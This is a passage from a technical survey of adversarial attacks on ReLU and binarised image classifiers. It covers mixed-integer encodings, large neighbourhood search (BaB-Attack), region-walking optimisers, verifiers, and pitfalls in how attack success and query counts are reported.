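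The results varied a lot between networks. The most striking come from an MNIST network adversarially trained against attacks that limit the largest change to any pixel. Croce and colleagues attacked it under limits on Euclidean distance instead. The table gives robust accuracy on 500 images.

| Distance limit | PGD, one start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini–Wagner | Linear-region attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
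| 1.0 | 92.4% | 87.8% | 88.8% | 73.6% |
| 1.5 | 88.6% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 25.8% |
| 2.0 | 81.2% | 53.6% | 64.4% | 3.2% |
| 2.5 | 75.8% | 24.8% | 53.8% | 0.4% |

At a limit of 2.0, an evaluator running PGD with 10,000 restarts would have judged this network fairly robust, even though almost every image had an adversarial example.

This is an extreme case, however. On an MNIST network trained against Euclidean changes, PGD with 10,000 restarts was stronger than the region attack at a limit of 2.5, leaving 36.6% robust accuracy against 41.6%. On CIFAR-10 the Carlini–Wagner attack was slightly stronger on average, and on the network with 2.9 million neurons the region attack and PGD stayed within three points of each other. The region attack was also slow, taking 150 hours on one graphics processor for 500 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 55 for Carlini–Wagner and 18 per distance limit for PGD.

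An attack may not need to take the boundaries between regions into account. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) introduces FAB, which uses the linear formula at the current image to estimate the decision boundary and steps there, even if that point lies in a different region. A bias towards the original image keeps the distance small. Across 30 combinations of network and Euclidean distance limit on MNIST and CIFAR-10, FAB reduced average robust accuracy to 35.57%, compared with 36.97% for the linear-region attack, 44.94% for PGD and 45.09% for Carlini–Wagner.

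So most of the advantage over PGD seems to come from aiming at the decision boundary, and little from solving each region exactly. FAB's steps also depend on the gradient's direction but not its size, which protects it from some kinds of gradient masking. Masking is a likely reason PGD did so badly on the MNIST network in the table.

### Three ways to walk

Some researchers in operations research do move from region to region. They often use a trained network in place of a function that is hard to evaluate, and look for the input that maximises the network's output. Lowering a margin is the same problem, except that the quantity is minimised.

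Perakis and Tsiourvas (2022), in *Optimizing Objective Functions from Trained ReLU Neural Networks via Sampling*, deal with the corner problem by checking every region at the corner. Their walk starts from a random input and solves the linear program of its region. At the solution, a solver chooses the states of the neurons whose sum is zero, while all other neurons keep their current states. This is a small mixed-integer program (MIP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers, here 0 for off and 1 for on. Its solution is the best point in all the regions that meet at the corner. The walk repeats this step until nothing improves, then samples a new start. On a random two-layer network with 1,000 inputs, it reached an output of 7.50 within an hour, while a solver working on the full MIP, with every neuron free, reached 5.97.

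The walk in *Optimization Over Trained Neural Networks* (Tong, Cai and Serra, 2024) solves only one linear program per step. After moving to the solution, it continues in the same direction for another 1% of the distance it just moved. This usually takes it past the edge and into the interior of a single new region, whose linear program it solves next. The overshoot must be small enough not to skip a region and large enough for the computer to distinguish the new point from the old one. The walk stops when the next region offers nothing better.

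From the same point, a step of the MIP walk always does at least as well as a step of the linear-program walk. But the number of free neurons at a corner grows with the network, and the time for a MIP can grow exponentially with them. Tong and colleagues counted how many walks each method finished in an hour on random networks:

| Layers × neurons | Inputs | Linear-program walk | MIP walk |
|---|---|---|---|
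| 1 × 100 | 10 | 2,882 | 2,562 |
| 1 × 500 | 100 | 80 | 4.4 |
| 2 × 100 | 100 | 331 | 40 |
| 3 × 100 | 1,000 | 34 | 4.2 |
| 3 × 500 | 1,000 | 3 | 1 |

On the smallest network the two are about equally fast, and on most others the faster step allows roughly eight to eighteen times as many walks. Across all networks, the linear-program walk's best result was at least 1% better in 64.4% of cases and at least 1% worse in 12.2%.

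Even a linear program takes a lot of computation on a wide network, so Tong, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization over Trained Neural Networks*, went back to gradient steps, which need only a forward and a backward pass. They scale each step to the size of the regions. For each neuron, they divide the distance of its sum from zero by how fast the sum changes along the gradient. The smallest ratio gives the distance to the next edge. If the planned step would cross too few regions, they lengthen it. This roughly doubles the computation per step. After a series of tiny improvements, the walk restarts from a randomly shifted copy of its best input.

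The experiments covered 36 network shapes, with 20 networks of each shape and two hours per run. The scaled gradient walk did best on networks with six or eight layers. The linear-program walk did best on the three smallest combinations of depth and width, and its relative performance improved as the runs went on, as one would expect of a method with slow but productive steps. The gradient methods had some advantage because each received almost 19 hours of tuning per network shape before the timed runs.

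All 720 networks had random, untrained weights, so the study is evidence about optimising piecewise linear functions, not about attacks on trained classifiers. There is also reason to doubt that the gain carries over to such attacks. In these random networks the gradient shrinks with depth, so a step proportional to it becomes too short, and the scaling corrects this. PGD under a limit on the largest change uses only the sign of the gradient, so its steps don't shrink.

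### A test on handwritten digits

Tong and colleagues included one attack on a trained classifier in 2024. The network had two layers of 500 neurons and classified 97.04% of MNIST test images correctly. For each of 50 images, the task was to raise the score of one wrong but likely class as far as possible above that of the true class. The changes to all pixels could total at most 5, enough to turn five black pixels white. The linear-program walk and Gurobi, a commercial solver working on the full MIP, each had an hour.

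The walk found adversarial inputs for five images (10%) on which Gurobi found none. The walk's best score difference was at least 1% better than Gurobi's on 68% of the images, and Gurobi's was at least 1% better than the walk's on 30%. The margin tended to be larger on the images where the walk did better.

The five images are a better measure than the 68%, because only the sign of the margin matters to an attacker, but there are only five of them. The test includes no gradient attack, although PGD would need only seconds per image on a network this small. The result therefore shows that walking between regions can beat an exact solver that runs out of time, but not that it finds anything the usual attacks would miss.

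### Where the walks stop

The three-neuron network shows how all of these methods can fail. Suppose the search starts at x = 0.1, where f is 0.3. The slope is positive, so gradient descent moves left. With steps of 0.03, x falls to 0.01 and then alternates between −0.02 and 0.01 forever, because the slope is negative at −0.02. Longer steps also jump back and forth across zero. The search reaches the region that contains the adversarial inputs only if the fixed step exceeds 1.5, three-quarters of the whole interval.

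The MIP walk minimises f over the region from 0 to 0.5 and arrives at x = 0, where f = 0.2. The first and second neurons both have a sum of zero there, so the walk frees them. The third has a sum of −0.5, so it stays fixed in its off state. The search now covers the range from −1 to 0.5, but the lowest value of f in that range is still 0.2, so the walk stops.

The linear-program walk also reaches x = 0 and then steps to x = −0.001. The best point in the region from −1 to 0 is again x = 0, so this walk ends there too, even though f(1) is −0.3.

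The gradient at x = 0 does not show this, because a neuron that is off contributes nothing to the gradient, and the third neuron, with its weight of −3, is off there. Yu and Gao (2024), in *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks*, describe this as a general weakness of gradient steps on ReLU networks. They also note that a gradient can mislead as soon as a step leaves the region where it was computed. They address both problems by treating the neurons' states as additional variables, so that each step can account for how switching a neuron would change the output.

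A random restart is simpler. Any start above 0.5 leads downhill to x = 1, and a uniform random start falls above 0.5 one time in four. The chance that ten restarts all miss that range is below 6%.

A random start is much less likely to succeed when the network has many inputs. Suppose the margin is the average of f over all the inputs. From a random start, about a quarter of the inputs end at 1, contributing −0.3 each, and the rest get stuck at 0, contributing 0.2 each. The average is negative only if more than 40% of the inputs end at 1. This happens in about 8% of random starts with ten inputs, about one in 3,000 with 100 inputs, and fewer than one in 10^18 with 784.

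The runs would also be misleadingly consistent. With 784 inputs, nearly all runs finish at different points with margins between 0.05 and 0.10, although a point with a margin of −0.3 exists. Mądry and colleagues saw the same pattern when they restarted PGD. Perakis and Tsiourvas prove that their walk, which restarts from random inputs, finds the best input with probability 1 if it can sample forever. The same is true here, but it doesn't help an attacker who has only an hour.

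The inputs in the example don't interact, which makes it easier to attack than a real network. An attacker could restart one input at a time, keep the others where they are, and soon have them all at 1. In a trained classifier, each pixel affects many neurons and each neuron depends on many pixels, so the attacker has to work out which parts of the current solution to change together.

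## Large neighbourhood search over neuron states

In the three-neuron network, the walks between linear regions stop at x = 0 because they never switch the third neuron on. An attacker can instead treat the neurons' on/off states as variables and optimise them with an integer-programming solver. Freeing every state guarantees the best answer but usually takes far too long. Large neighbourhood search (LNS) frees only some of the states, so the attacker has to decide which ones.

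### The attack as a mixed-integer program

For each ReLU neuron, let t be its weighted sum, a its output, and s its state, with 1 for on and 0 for off. Let l and u be numbers, computed in advance, such that t stays between them everywhere in the perturbation set. The MIP minimises the margin against one rival class under these constraints:

- Each image value stays within ε of the original and within the valid range.
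- t equals the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant.
- a ≥ 0 and a ≥ t.
- a ≤ u·s.
- a ≤ t − l·(1 − s).
- s is 0 or 1.

When s = 0, the fourth constraint gives a ≤ 0. Since a ≥ 0, the output a must be 0, and a ≥ t then means the sum t is at most 0. When s = 1, the fifth constraint gives a ≤ t. Combined with a ≥ t, this makes a = t, and a ≥ 0 then means t is at least 0. The constraints therefore reproduce max(0, t) exactly. With ten classes, the attacker solves nine such programs, one for each rival class.

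If l is positive, the neuron is on everywhere in the perturbation set and needs no variable. A neuron that is always off needs no variable either. For the others, l and u should be as close together as possible.

*Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) calls this encoding the big-M method, after the large constants l and u, and describes it as a practical way to build a trained network into a larger optimisation problem. Tong and colleagues point out that large constants make the solver's estimates poor. An alternative encoding avoids them but becomes too big to use.

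### How a solver searches the states

A MIP solver usually works by branch and bound. It first lets every s take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the MIP into a linear program. Every solution of the MIP is also a solution of this relaxed problem, so the relaxed problem's lowest value is a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, no adversarial input exists. Otherwise, the solver picks a neuron, makes one subproblem with it on and another with it off, and computes a bound for each.

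In the three-neuron network, the third neuron's sum is x − 0.5, which ranges from −1.5 to 0.5. At x = 0 the sum is −0.5, so the neuron is off in the real network. The relaxed problem can set s = 0.5, however, and both upper limits then allow an output of 0.25. With a weight of −3, this output lowers f from 0.2 to −0.55. The relaxed solution therefore looks like an adversarial input, but the real network gives f(0) = 0.2.

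Splitting on the third neuron determines whether an adversarial input exists. When the neuron is off, x is at most 0.5 and the lower bound is 0.2, so that half contains no adversarial input. When it is on, x is at least 0.5 and the lowest value is −0.3, at x = 1. The real network gives the same value there, so x = 1 is an adversarial input.

Given enough time, this procedure finds the lowest margin in the whole perturbation set. But each split can double the number of subproblems, and Zhang and colleagues note that a solver can take hours even on a small network.

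### Freeing some neurons and fixing the rest

LNS keeps a good solution, frees some of its variables, fixes the rest at their current values, and uses a solver to find the best values for the free ones. *G-LNS* (2026) traces the method to a 1998 paper by Shaw and describes each round as destroying part of a solution and then repairing it.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixed-Integer Linear Optimization via Learning-Based Two-Layer Large Neighborhood Search*, give a formal version. Applied to an attack, let ŝ be the activation pattern of the current input and F the set of neurons to fix. Each round solves

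minimise f(x), subject to the MIP's constraints and sᵢ = ŝᵢ for every neuron i in F.

The current input satisfies all these constraints, so the best solution is at least as good. If the solver finds an improvement, the search moves to that input and chooses a new F. If not, the current input is a local minimum for that neighbourhood, and the search frees more neurons.

Suppose the attacker starts at x = 0.1 in the three-neuron network, fixes the first neuron off and the second on, and frees the third. The fixed states require x to be at least 0. The lowest f is 0.2 with the third neuron off and −0.3 with it on, so the solver moves to x = 1. This takes it past a peak of 0.7 at x = 0.5 that gradient descent cannot cross in small steps.

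| Method, starting from x = 0.1 | Free neurons | Final x | f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program for one region | none | 0 | 0.2 |
| MIP walk | first and second | 0 | 0.2 |
| LNS | third | 1 | −0.3 |
| Full MIP | all three | 1 | −0.3 |

The MIP walk of Perakis and Tsiourvas is a narrow form of LNS, since it frees only the neurons whose sums are zero at a corner. In general, LNS can free any neurons, including ones far from switching, and can change many of them in one move. The attack by Croce and Hein also reaches distant regions, but it picks them by sampling random points and solves each region separately.

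This example is too small to show the full benefit of LNS. The regions on either side of x = 0.5 are adjacent, so a search that checked every neighbouring region would also succeed. LNS helps more when several neurons have to switch together, because the solver's bounds let it discard many combinations without trying each one.

The example also depends on freeing the right neuron. If the attacker frees the first and fixes the other two, the search ends at x = 0. General-purpose solvers have several rules for this choice. Some free a random subset. Local branching lets any variables change, up to a fixed number. RINS frees the variables whose values differ between the current solution and the relaxed one. Here it would free the third neuron, which is off in the current solution and half on in the relaxed one.

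### BaB-Attack

Zhang and colleagues choose the neurons by looking at failed attacks. Their white-box method, BaB-Attack ("BaB" is short for branch and bound), keeps a pool of images in the perturbation set that almost fool the network, meaning their margins are small but positive. The first images in the pool come from a PGD variant that uses diverse random starts. The pool keeps the M images with the lowest margins, and no two may have the same activation pattern.

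More PGD steps from these images did not help, because gradient attacks had already optimised them. BaB-Attack therefore compares their activation patterns. If neuron i is on in k of the M images, its agreement is

c(i) = |k − M/2| / M + 0.5,

and its disagreement is 1 − c(i). Agreement is simply the share of the pool on the majority side. If a neuron is on in nine of ten images, its agreement is 0.9 and its disagreement 0.1.

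For LNS, the attack takes one of the best images in the pool, frees the neurons with enough disagreement and fixes the rest at that image's states. A MIP solver then looks for the lowest margin. If the result is not adversarial, it goes into the pool and can be the starting image for a later round.

The published formula frees a neuron if its disagreement is at least a threshold, which is 0 in the experiments. Read literally, this frees every neuron and turns LNS into the full MIP. The intended rule must be to free only neurons with disagreement above 0, which are those on which the pool is not unanimous.

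Under this rule, LNS can combine states that different images in the pool already have. In the earlier example with 784 inputs, a random run moves only about a quarter of them to 1 and leaves the rest near 0. Suppose the pool holds the results of 20 such runs. The chance that all 20 left a given input near 0 is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, so the runs differ on all but two or three of the 784 inputs. The best setting of the free neurons moves all the inputs that differ to 1 and gives a margin of almost −0.3.

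LNS tries a neuron state only if at least one image in the pool has it. Suppose a network has a single input x and the pool contains only x = −0.02 and x = 0.01. The first two neurons differ between these images, and the third is off in both. The attack then frees the wrong neurons and stops at x = 0.

### Diving and beam search

While LNS runs on ordinary processors, a graphics processor runs a separate search that starts with no neurons fixed. It uses α,β-CROWN, a verifier that computes lower bounds by passing simple linear limits through the network layer by layer. This is much faster than solving a linear program for each subproblem. The search goes as follows:

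1. Choose eight neurons and fix them in every possible way, which gives 256 subproblems.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin in each subproblem, and discard those with a positive bound.
3. Draw a limited number of the others at random, with probability proportional to exp(−0.1 × bound).
4. Fix eight more neurons in each of the chosen subproblems, and repeat.

Zhang and colleagues call this a beam search because it keeps only a limited number of subproblems at each depth. The random draw favours low bounds only mildly. A subproblem with a bound of −10 is about 2.5 times as likely to be drawn first as one with a bound of −1. Ordinary verifiers must eventually deal with every subproblem, and tend to build a wide, shallow tree. An attack needs just one adversarial input, so it can go deep quickly and ignore the other subproblems.

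Before the beam search has fixed every neuron, the attack passes promising subproblems to the MIP solver. To make them smaller, it also fixes neurons at the states the pool shares if their agreement reaches a second threshold, set to 1.0 in the experiments. This step is called diving because it goes deep into the tree without checking the alternatives. The solver gets between 30 seconds and six minutes for each subproblem, depending on the model.

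At these settings, diving and LNS both fix exactly the neurons on which the pool is unanimous, and they fix them in the same states, but a dive must also keep the states chosen by the beam search.

The beam search can make up for states missing from the pool. In the single-input example, it would discard the half with the third neuron off, because the bound there is positive, and find x = 1 in the other half. The verifier also produces new candidate images during the beam search, and these can add new states to the pool.

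### Tests on hard instances

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack on hard instances, which are inputs that standard attacks can't break and a verifier can't prove safe. Two PGD variants, each with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, had failed on every image, as had AutoAttack. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had failed to prove any of the images safe.

Six models had enough hard instances for a useful test. The table compares BaB-Attack with Gurobi solving the full MIP. Both had eight processor cores and an hour per image, and the times are averages over successful runs.

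| Model | ε | Hard instances | Full MIP | BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 0.3 | 47 | 20 in 66 s | 20 in 36 s |
| MNIST B | 0.3 | 616 | 20 in 2,210 s | 32 in 167 s |
| CIFAR-10 C | 2/255 | 151 | 3 in 989 s | 3 in 55 s |
| CIFAR-10 D | 2/255 | 265 | 1 in 867 s | 1 in 96 s |
| CIFAR-10 E | 2/255 | 914 | 3 in 1,852 s | 6 in 108 s |
| CIFAR-10 F | 2/255 | 1,207 | 9 in 938 s | 26 in 66 s |
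| Total | | 3,200 | 56 | 88 |

BaB-Attack broke 2.8% of the hard instances and the full MIP broke 1.8%. Model A is an outlier, since each method broke 20 of its 47 images. On the other five models, BaB-Attack broke 68 of 3,153 images and the full MIP broke 36. BaB-Attack was also 9 to 18 times faster on these models, although it had a graphics processor for its beam search as well as the eight cores.

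Nobody knows how many of the remaining 3,112 images have adversarial inputs, so the low percentages don't show that BaB-Attack is a poor search. A fairer test would use images for which the answer is known. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses a MIP to compute the exact distance at which another class's score first equals the true class's. The paper uses these distances to build safe test cases for verifiers, but setting the perturbation limit just above the distance would also give a test case that an attack ought to break. This works only for networks small enough to solve exactly.

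Zhang and colleagues ran six more input-space attacks on the same images. Square Attack, with 7,000 queries and 20 restarts, broke four images on model A and three on model B. A stronger setting of AutoAttack broke two on model A, and an attack that searches over distributions of images broke one image on each of models B and F. FAB and two variants of repeated FGSM broke none.

So input-space attacks found at most 11 of these adversarial inputs, compared with 88 for BaB-Attack. The filter partly explains the gap. AutoAttack includes both FAB and Square Attack, so the test contains only images on which their standard versions had already failed. The time allowed also differed greatly. Square Attack averaged 8 to 12 seconds per image, and nobody tested what it would find in an hour.

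### What LNS contributes

To see which parts of BaB-Attack mattered, Zhang and colleagues removed some of them and reran the attack on the two MNIST models:

| Version | Model A, of 20 | Model B, of 616 |
|---|---|---|
| Random search from the top | 8 | 4 |
| Beam search | 16 | 6 |
| Beam search and diving | 16 | 10 |
| Beam search and LNS | 20 | 31 |
| Beam search, diving and LNS | 20 | 32 |

On model B, LNS added 25 successes to the beam search alone, while diving added four, or only one when LNS was already in use. Adding LNS put BaB-Attack ahead of the full MIP solver, which broke 20 images on each model. Without LNS, the attack did worse than the solver.

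Because diving and LNS fix the same neurons for a given pool, the difference between 10 and 31 suggests that the beam search's choices often exclude the adversarial inputs. The difference also further supports reading the threshold as a disagreement above 0. If LNS had freed every neuron, it would have had three minutes to solve the full MIP, whose successful runs on model B took 37 minutes on average.

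The ablation doesn't test freeing the same number of neurons at random, so it doesn't show whether choosing them by the pool's disagreement helps or whether any smaller MIP would work as well. It also doesn't test LNS alone, so it doesn't show whether the beam search is necessary.

Two small MNIST networks are also a narrow basis for conclusions about LNS in general. The test on model A used only the 20 images already known to be breakable, so two versions reached the maximum and the test doesn't show which is better. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from one network, at one value of ε. Model F, where BaB-Attack had its largest lead over the full MIP, was not included in the ablation.

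### Where the method stops working

BaB-Attack often takes minutes per image, while gradient attacks usually take seconds. Zhang and colleagues recommend it only for images on which faster attacks fail. They designed it for networks that a verifier can handle, and exclude large vision models. The networks in their main tests had only two convolutional layers, followed by two or three fully connected ones.

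The encoding also requires a network made of linear pieces, such as a ReLU network. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) notes that branch and bound works for any network whose outputs the verifier can bound. A network with smooth activation functions therefore can't be encoded as this kind of MIP, but some searches over subproblems can still be used on it.

### Networks without useful gradients

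Integer programming is particularly attractive for binarised neural networks, in which every weight is −1 or 1 and every hidden neuron outputs −1 or 1. These networks use little memory and power, so they suit small devices. As an input value changes, the network's scores stay constant and then jump, so the gradient is zero wherever it exists. Gradient attacks replace each jump with a slope to get a nonzero gradient, but that gradient belongs to a different network.

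*Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) formulates the attack as a mixed-integer program with one on/off variable per neuron. On a network with two layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.01, Gurobi took 27 seconds on average to find the best attack. With 200 neurons per layer it took 777 seconds, and most runs with larger ε timed out.

They therefore built IProp, which solves one layer at a time, from the output back to the image. In the last hidden layer, it is easy to see which state of each neuron favours the wrong class. Ignoring any rescaling, flipping a neuron whose weights to the two classes differ changes the score difference by 4. If the true class leads by 10, three such flips in the right direction are enough to put the wrong class ahead.

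The hard part is finding an image that produces those flips. Each round of IProp goes as follows:

1. Keep the last-layer neurons that already favour the wrong class, and pick a few others to flip.
2. Solve a small MIP for the states in the layer before that would produce as many of these targets as possible. If several solutions are equally good, take the one closest to the current states.
3. Repeat for each earlier layer, and finally for the image itself, within the limit ε.
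4. Run the new image through the network, and keep it only if it improves the score difference.

The number of neurons to flip starts at 5% of the layer and halves after every five rounds without an improvement. Small steps help because the MIPs for the hidden layers do not constrain the image, so a large set of targets may be reachable from one layer to the next but impossible for any allowed image.

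Like LNS, IProp uses exact solves inside a greedy local search, but it divides the problem by layer instead of freeing neurons throughout the network. In tests on 100 images each from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains clothing pictures, IProp beat repeated FGSM on nearly all the networks. FGSM improved little after about 30 seconds, and IProp usually overtook it a few seconds later. Running FGSM for five seconds and starting IProp from the result could raise IProp's success rate considerably, so the gradient helped in choosing a starting point even when it was misleading.

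IProp can't prove that an image is safe. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (Kim and Luedtke, 2025) works in the opposite direction, from the image to the output. At each layer, it derives constraints that every reachable set of states must satisfy. These constraints strengthen the MIP and let it prove safety for larger perturbations than earlier integer-programming methods could in the same time.

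### Verifiers that look for counterexamples first

Verifiers for ReLU networks have also started to search more like attacks. A verifier can stop as soon as it finds an adversarial input, which it treats as a counterexample to safety, so the order in which it visits subproblems matters. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, introduced ABONN, which gives each unsettled subproblem the score

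λ · depth / K + (1 − λ) · p / p_min.

Here depth is the number of neurons already fixed, K is the number of neurons in the network, p is the subproblem's negative lower bound, and p_min is the lowest bound. A counterexample seems more likely where the score is higher. ABONN mostly explores branches with high scores but sometimes tries rarely visited ones, in case the scores are misleading.

With λ = 0.5, the bound dominates this score. On the largest network tested, with 6,756 neurons, fixing 20 more neurons adds only 0.0015. ABONN therefore chooses subproblems largely by their bounds, as BaB-Attack's beam search does. Unlike BaB-Attack, it keeps the subproblems it passes over, so it can still prove an image safe if it has time to finish.

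With a limit of 1,000 seconds per problem, ABONN settled 397 of 552 problems. The same verifier settled 230 when it visited subproblems in breadth-first order, and α,β-CROWN settled 249. ABONN's gain over the breadth-first version came entirely from three CIFAR-10 networks, and it settled slightly fewer problems on the two MNIST networks.

*Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, which uses the same score. One version always follows the higher-scoring branch. The other adapts simulated annealing, with a temperature that starts at 1 and falls by 1% per round. If two branches differ in score by 0.2, this version takes the worse one 41% of the time at first, and 7% of the time after about 230 rounds, when the temperature has reached 0.1.

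The greedy version settled 539 of 690 problems and the annealing version 510, compared with 276 for breadth-first search and 307 for α,β-CROWN. But the annealing version settled 11 problems that the greedy one did not. Repeated runs with different random choices also found counterexamples that ABONN had not.

Most of Oliva's speed-up came on problems with a counterexample, as expected from its design. The comparison with α,β-CROWN is less convincing in both studies because the machines they describe have no graphics processor, which α,β-CROWN is built to use. Neither study lists a gradient attack among its baselines, and the problems had not gone through a filter like the one for BaB-Attack, so PGD might have found many of the same counterexamples in seconds.

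Work in 2026 has concentrated on which neuron to split. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits a neuron whose relaxed output is badly wrong at the false counterexample from the relaxed problem. In the three-neuron network, that is the third neuron, the only one with the wrong output at x = 0. Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, test the effect of possible splits before choosing one, and report solving up to 57% more problems. *FormuEvo* (2026) uses language models to look for MIP encodings that solve faster, and one of its test problems is finding adversarial inputs. A faster encoding could help LNS, since every round solves a MIP.

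Recent papers on LNS use it for purposes other than attacking classifiers. In *G-LNS*, language models write the rules for destroying and repairing solutions. *Large Neighborhood Search meets Iterative Neural Constraint Heuristics* (2026) uses a neural network for the repair step in constraint problems, and *Regularized Large Neighborhood Search* (2026) makes LNS part of a model during training. No attack published in 2026 appears to have adopted BaB-Attack's search over neuron states.

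## How success is counted

Robust accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on a network's true robustness, because a failed attack doesn't prove an image safe. Verified accuracy, the share of test images that a verifier has proved safe, is a lower bound.

### How far apart the bounds are

Zhang and colleagues tested BaB-Attack starting from 10,000 test images per model. MNIST model B classified 9,633 of them correctly. Standard attacks succeeded on 2,271 of these and the verifier proved 6,746 safe, which left 616 hard instances. The number of safe images is therefore between 6,746, if none of the hard instances are safe, and 7,362, if all of them are, which puts true robustness between 67.46% and 73.62%. BaB-Attack succeeded on 32 of the hard instances, which lowers the upper bound to 73.30%.

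| Model | Correct | Broken | Verified | Bounds | Top after BaB-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 9,794 | 1,576 | 8,171 | 81.71–82.18% | 81.98% |
| MNIST B | 9,633 | 2,271 | 6,746 | 67.46–73.62% | 73.30% |
| CIFAR-10 D | 6,873 | 1,643 | 4,965 | 49.65–52.30% | 52.29% |
| CIFAR-10 E | 7,418 | 2,069 | 4,435 | 44.35–53.49% | 53.43% |
| CIFAR-10 F | 6,314 | 4,207 | 900 | 9.00–21.07% | 20.81% |
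| CIFAR-10 G | 6,086 | 1,071 | 5,015 | 50.15–50.15% | – |

Model G has no hard instances, so its lower and upper bounds are equal and its robustness on these images is exactly 50.15%. Its designers trained it to be easy to verify. Model F had ordinary adversarial training, and its bounds are 12 percentage points apart.

Attacks and verifiers can also rank networks differently. The four CIFAR-10 models in the table all had the same limit of 2/255. Model E has the highest robust accuracy under attack, and model G has the highest verified accuracy. E's true robust accuracy could be from 44.35% to 53.43%, so it is not known whether E or G is more robust.

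The lower bound also relies on the verifier having no bugs. *Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, reports that the SoundnessBench benchmark exposed bugs in three established verifiers. An adversarial input is easier to trust, because anyone can run the network on it and see the wrong answer.

### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) divides attacks into two families. Fixed-budget attacks, such as PGD, Square Attack and Sparse-RS, look for a perturbation that causes a misclassification within a set limit (20 pixels, for example). Minimum-change attacks, such as FAB and the linear-region attack, look for the smallest perturbation that causes one.

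Let r(x) be the size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify image x. A change within budget k can cause a misclassification exactly when r(x) ≤ k, so a perfect minimum-change attack and a perfect fixed-budget attack would agree on which images are vulnerable at that budget. Real attacks are imperfect, and each kind tends to score poorly on the measure used for the other.

Suppose a minimum-change attack succeeds on five images by changing 2, 3, 5, 22 and 24 pixels. A fixed-budget attack with a limit of 20 pixels succeeds on four of them and changes all 20 each time. At that limit, the fixed-budget attack has the higher success rate, 80% to 60%. But its median change is 20 pixels, compared with 5 for the minimum-change attack across all five images.

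σ-zero, a gradient attack that minimises the number of changed values, seems to have scored worse in one test because of how success was counted. Cinà and colleagues had tested 102 attacks, and σ-zero was among the few that consistently did best. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested it on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 20 pixels. It left a robust accuracy of 23.3%, while sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of fixed-budget attacks, left 6.3%. σ-zero wasn't given the budget, so it could succeed by changing 21 pixels and still be counted as failing. It also minimises changed colour values, not pixels, and 20 changed values can lie in anywhere from seven to 20 pixels. This mismatch doesn't always put σ-zero behind. On one ImageNet network with a budget of 50 pixels, it left a robust accuracy of 6.9%, slightly better than the ensemble's 7.6%.

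A success rate at one budget may also not represent success at other budgets. Cinà and colleagues therefore prefer a curve of robust accuracy against the size of the allowed change. A minimum-change attack gives the whole curve from one run per image. For fixed-budget attacks, *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used binary search to find the smallest budget ε at which an adversarial input exists, repeating the attack at each step. This can overestimate ε, because an imperfect attack may miss an adversarial input at a smaller budget.

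AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, scores an attack by the area between its curve and the best result of any tested attack at each size. An attack that matches the best result at every size scores 1. Such an attack may still have missed many adversarial inputs, because all the attacks compared use gradients and could miss the same ones.

### Averages that hide failures

Average query counts are easy to misread when attacks succeed on different numbers of images. Suppose two attacks each have a cap of 10,000 queries per image. Attack A breaks 90% of images with a mean of 800 queries per success, and attack B breaks 60% with a mean of 200. B looks four times as efficient. Counting each failure as 10,000 queries gives

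A: 0.9 × 800 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,720

B: 0.6 × 200 + 0.4 × 10,000 = 4,120

and reverses the order.

Attack A can have a higher average query count than attack B even if A needs fewer queries on every image that both break. Suppose that, out of 100 images, A breaks the 60 easy ones with 150 queries each and 30 harder ones with 2,100 each, for an average of 800 over the 90 images it breaks. B breaks only the easy ones, with 200 queries each. A's average is higher only because A also succeeds on images where B fails.

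Some published tables average time or queries over successful runs only, which can make a weak attack look efficient. In Zhang and colleagues' ablation on MNIST model B, the weakest version of BaB-Attack averaged 49 seconds per success but broke only four images, while the full version averaged 167 seconds and broke 32. Zarzecki and Arabas also average queries over successful runs only. At their tightest limit with no size penalty, differential evolution succeeded on 2.60% of images with an average of 1.0 queries. Another optimiser never succeeded, but the table lists its average as 0.0, which looks like the best result in the column.

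Including the failures puts A and B in the right order in the example, but the result then depends heavily on the cap, because failures account for 1,000 of A's 1,720 queries and 4,000 of B's 4,120. It is more informative to plot a curve of the share of images that the attack breaks within q queries, for each q. In the example with easy and hard images, A reaches 60% at 150 queries and 90% at 2,100, while B reaches 60% at 200 and stays there. A's curve is never below B's, so A is at least as good at any query budget. When two curves cross, the better attack depends on the budget.

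### Counting the gradient

Queries are the natural unit for a black-box attack, since the network's owner may limit them or charge for them. An evaluator who has the weights cares more about computation. A forward pass computes the network's output, and a backward pass computes the gradient. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts a backward pass as two forward passes, so a gradient step, which needs one of each, takes as much computation as three queries. Comparing 10,000 gradient steps with 10,000 queries therefore gives the gradient attack three times the computation.

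Running time and pass count can rank methods differently. In that paper's timings on one graphics processor, 10,000 queries of Sparse-RS on each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took between 277 and 423 seconds. The same number of gradient steps took between 117 and 172 seconds, although by pass count they should take three times as long as the queries. The difference presumably comes from the software, so both passes and time are worth reporting.

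### Ensembles of attacks

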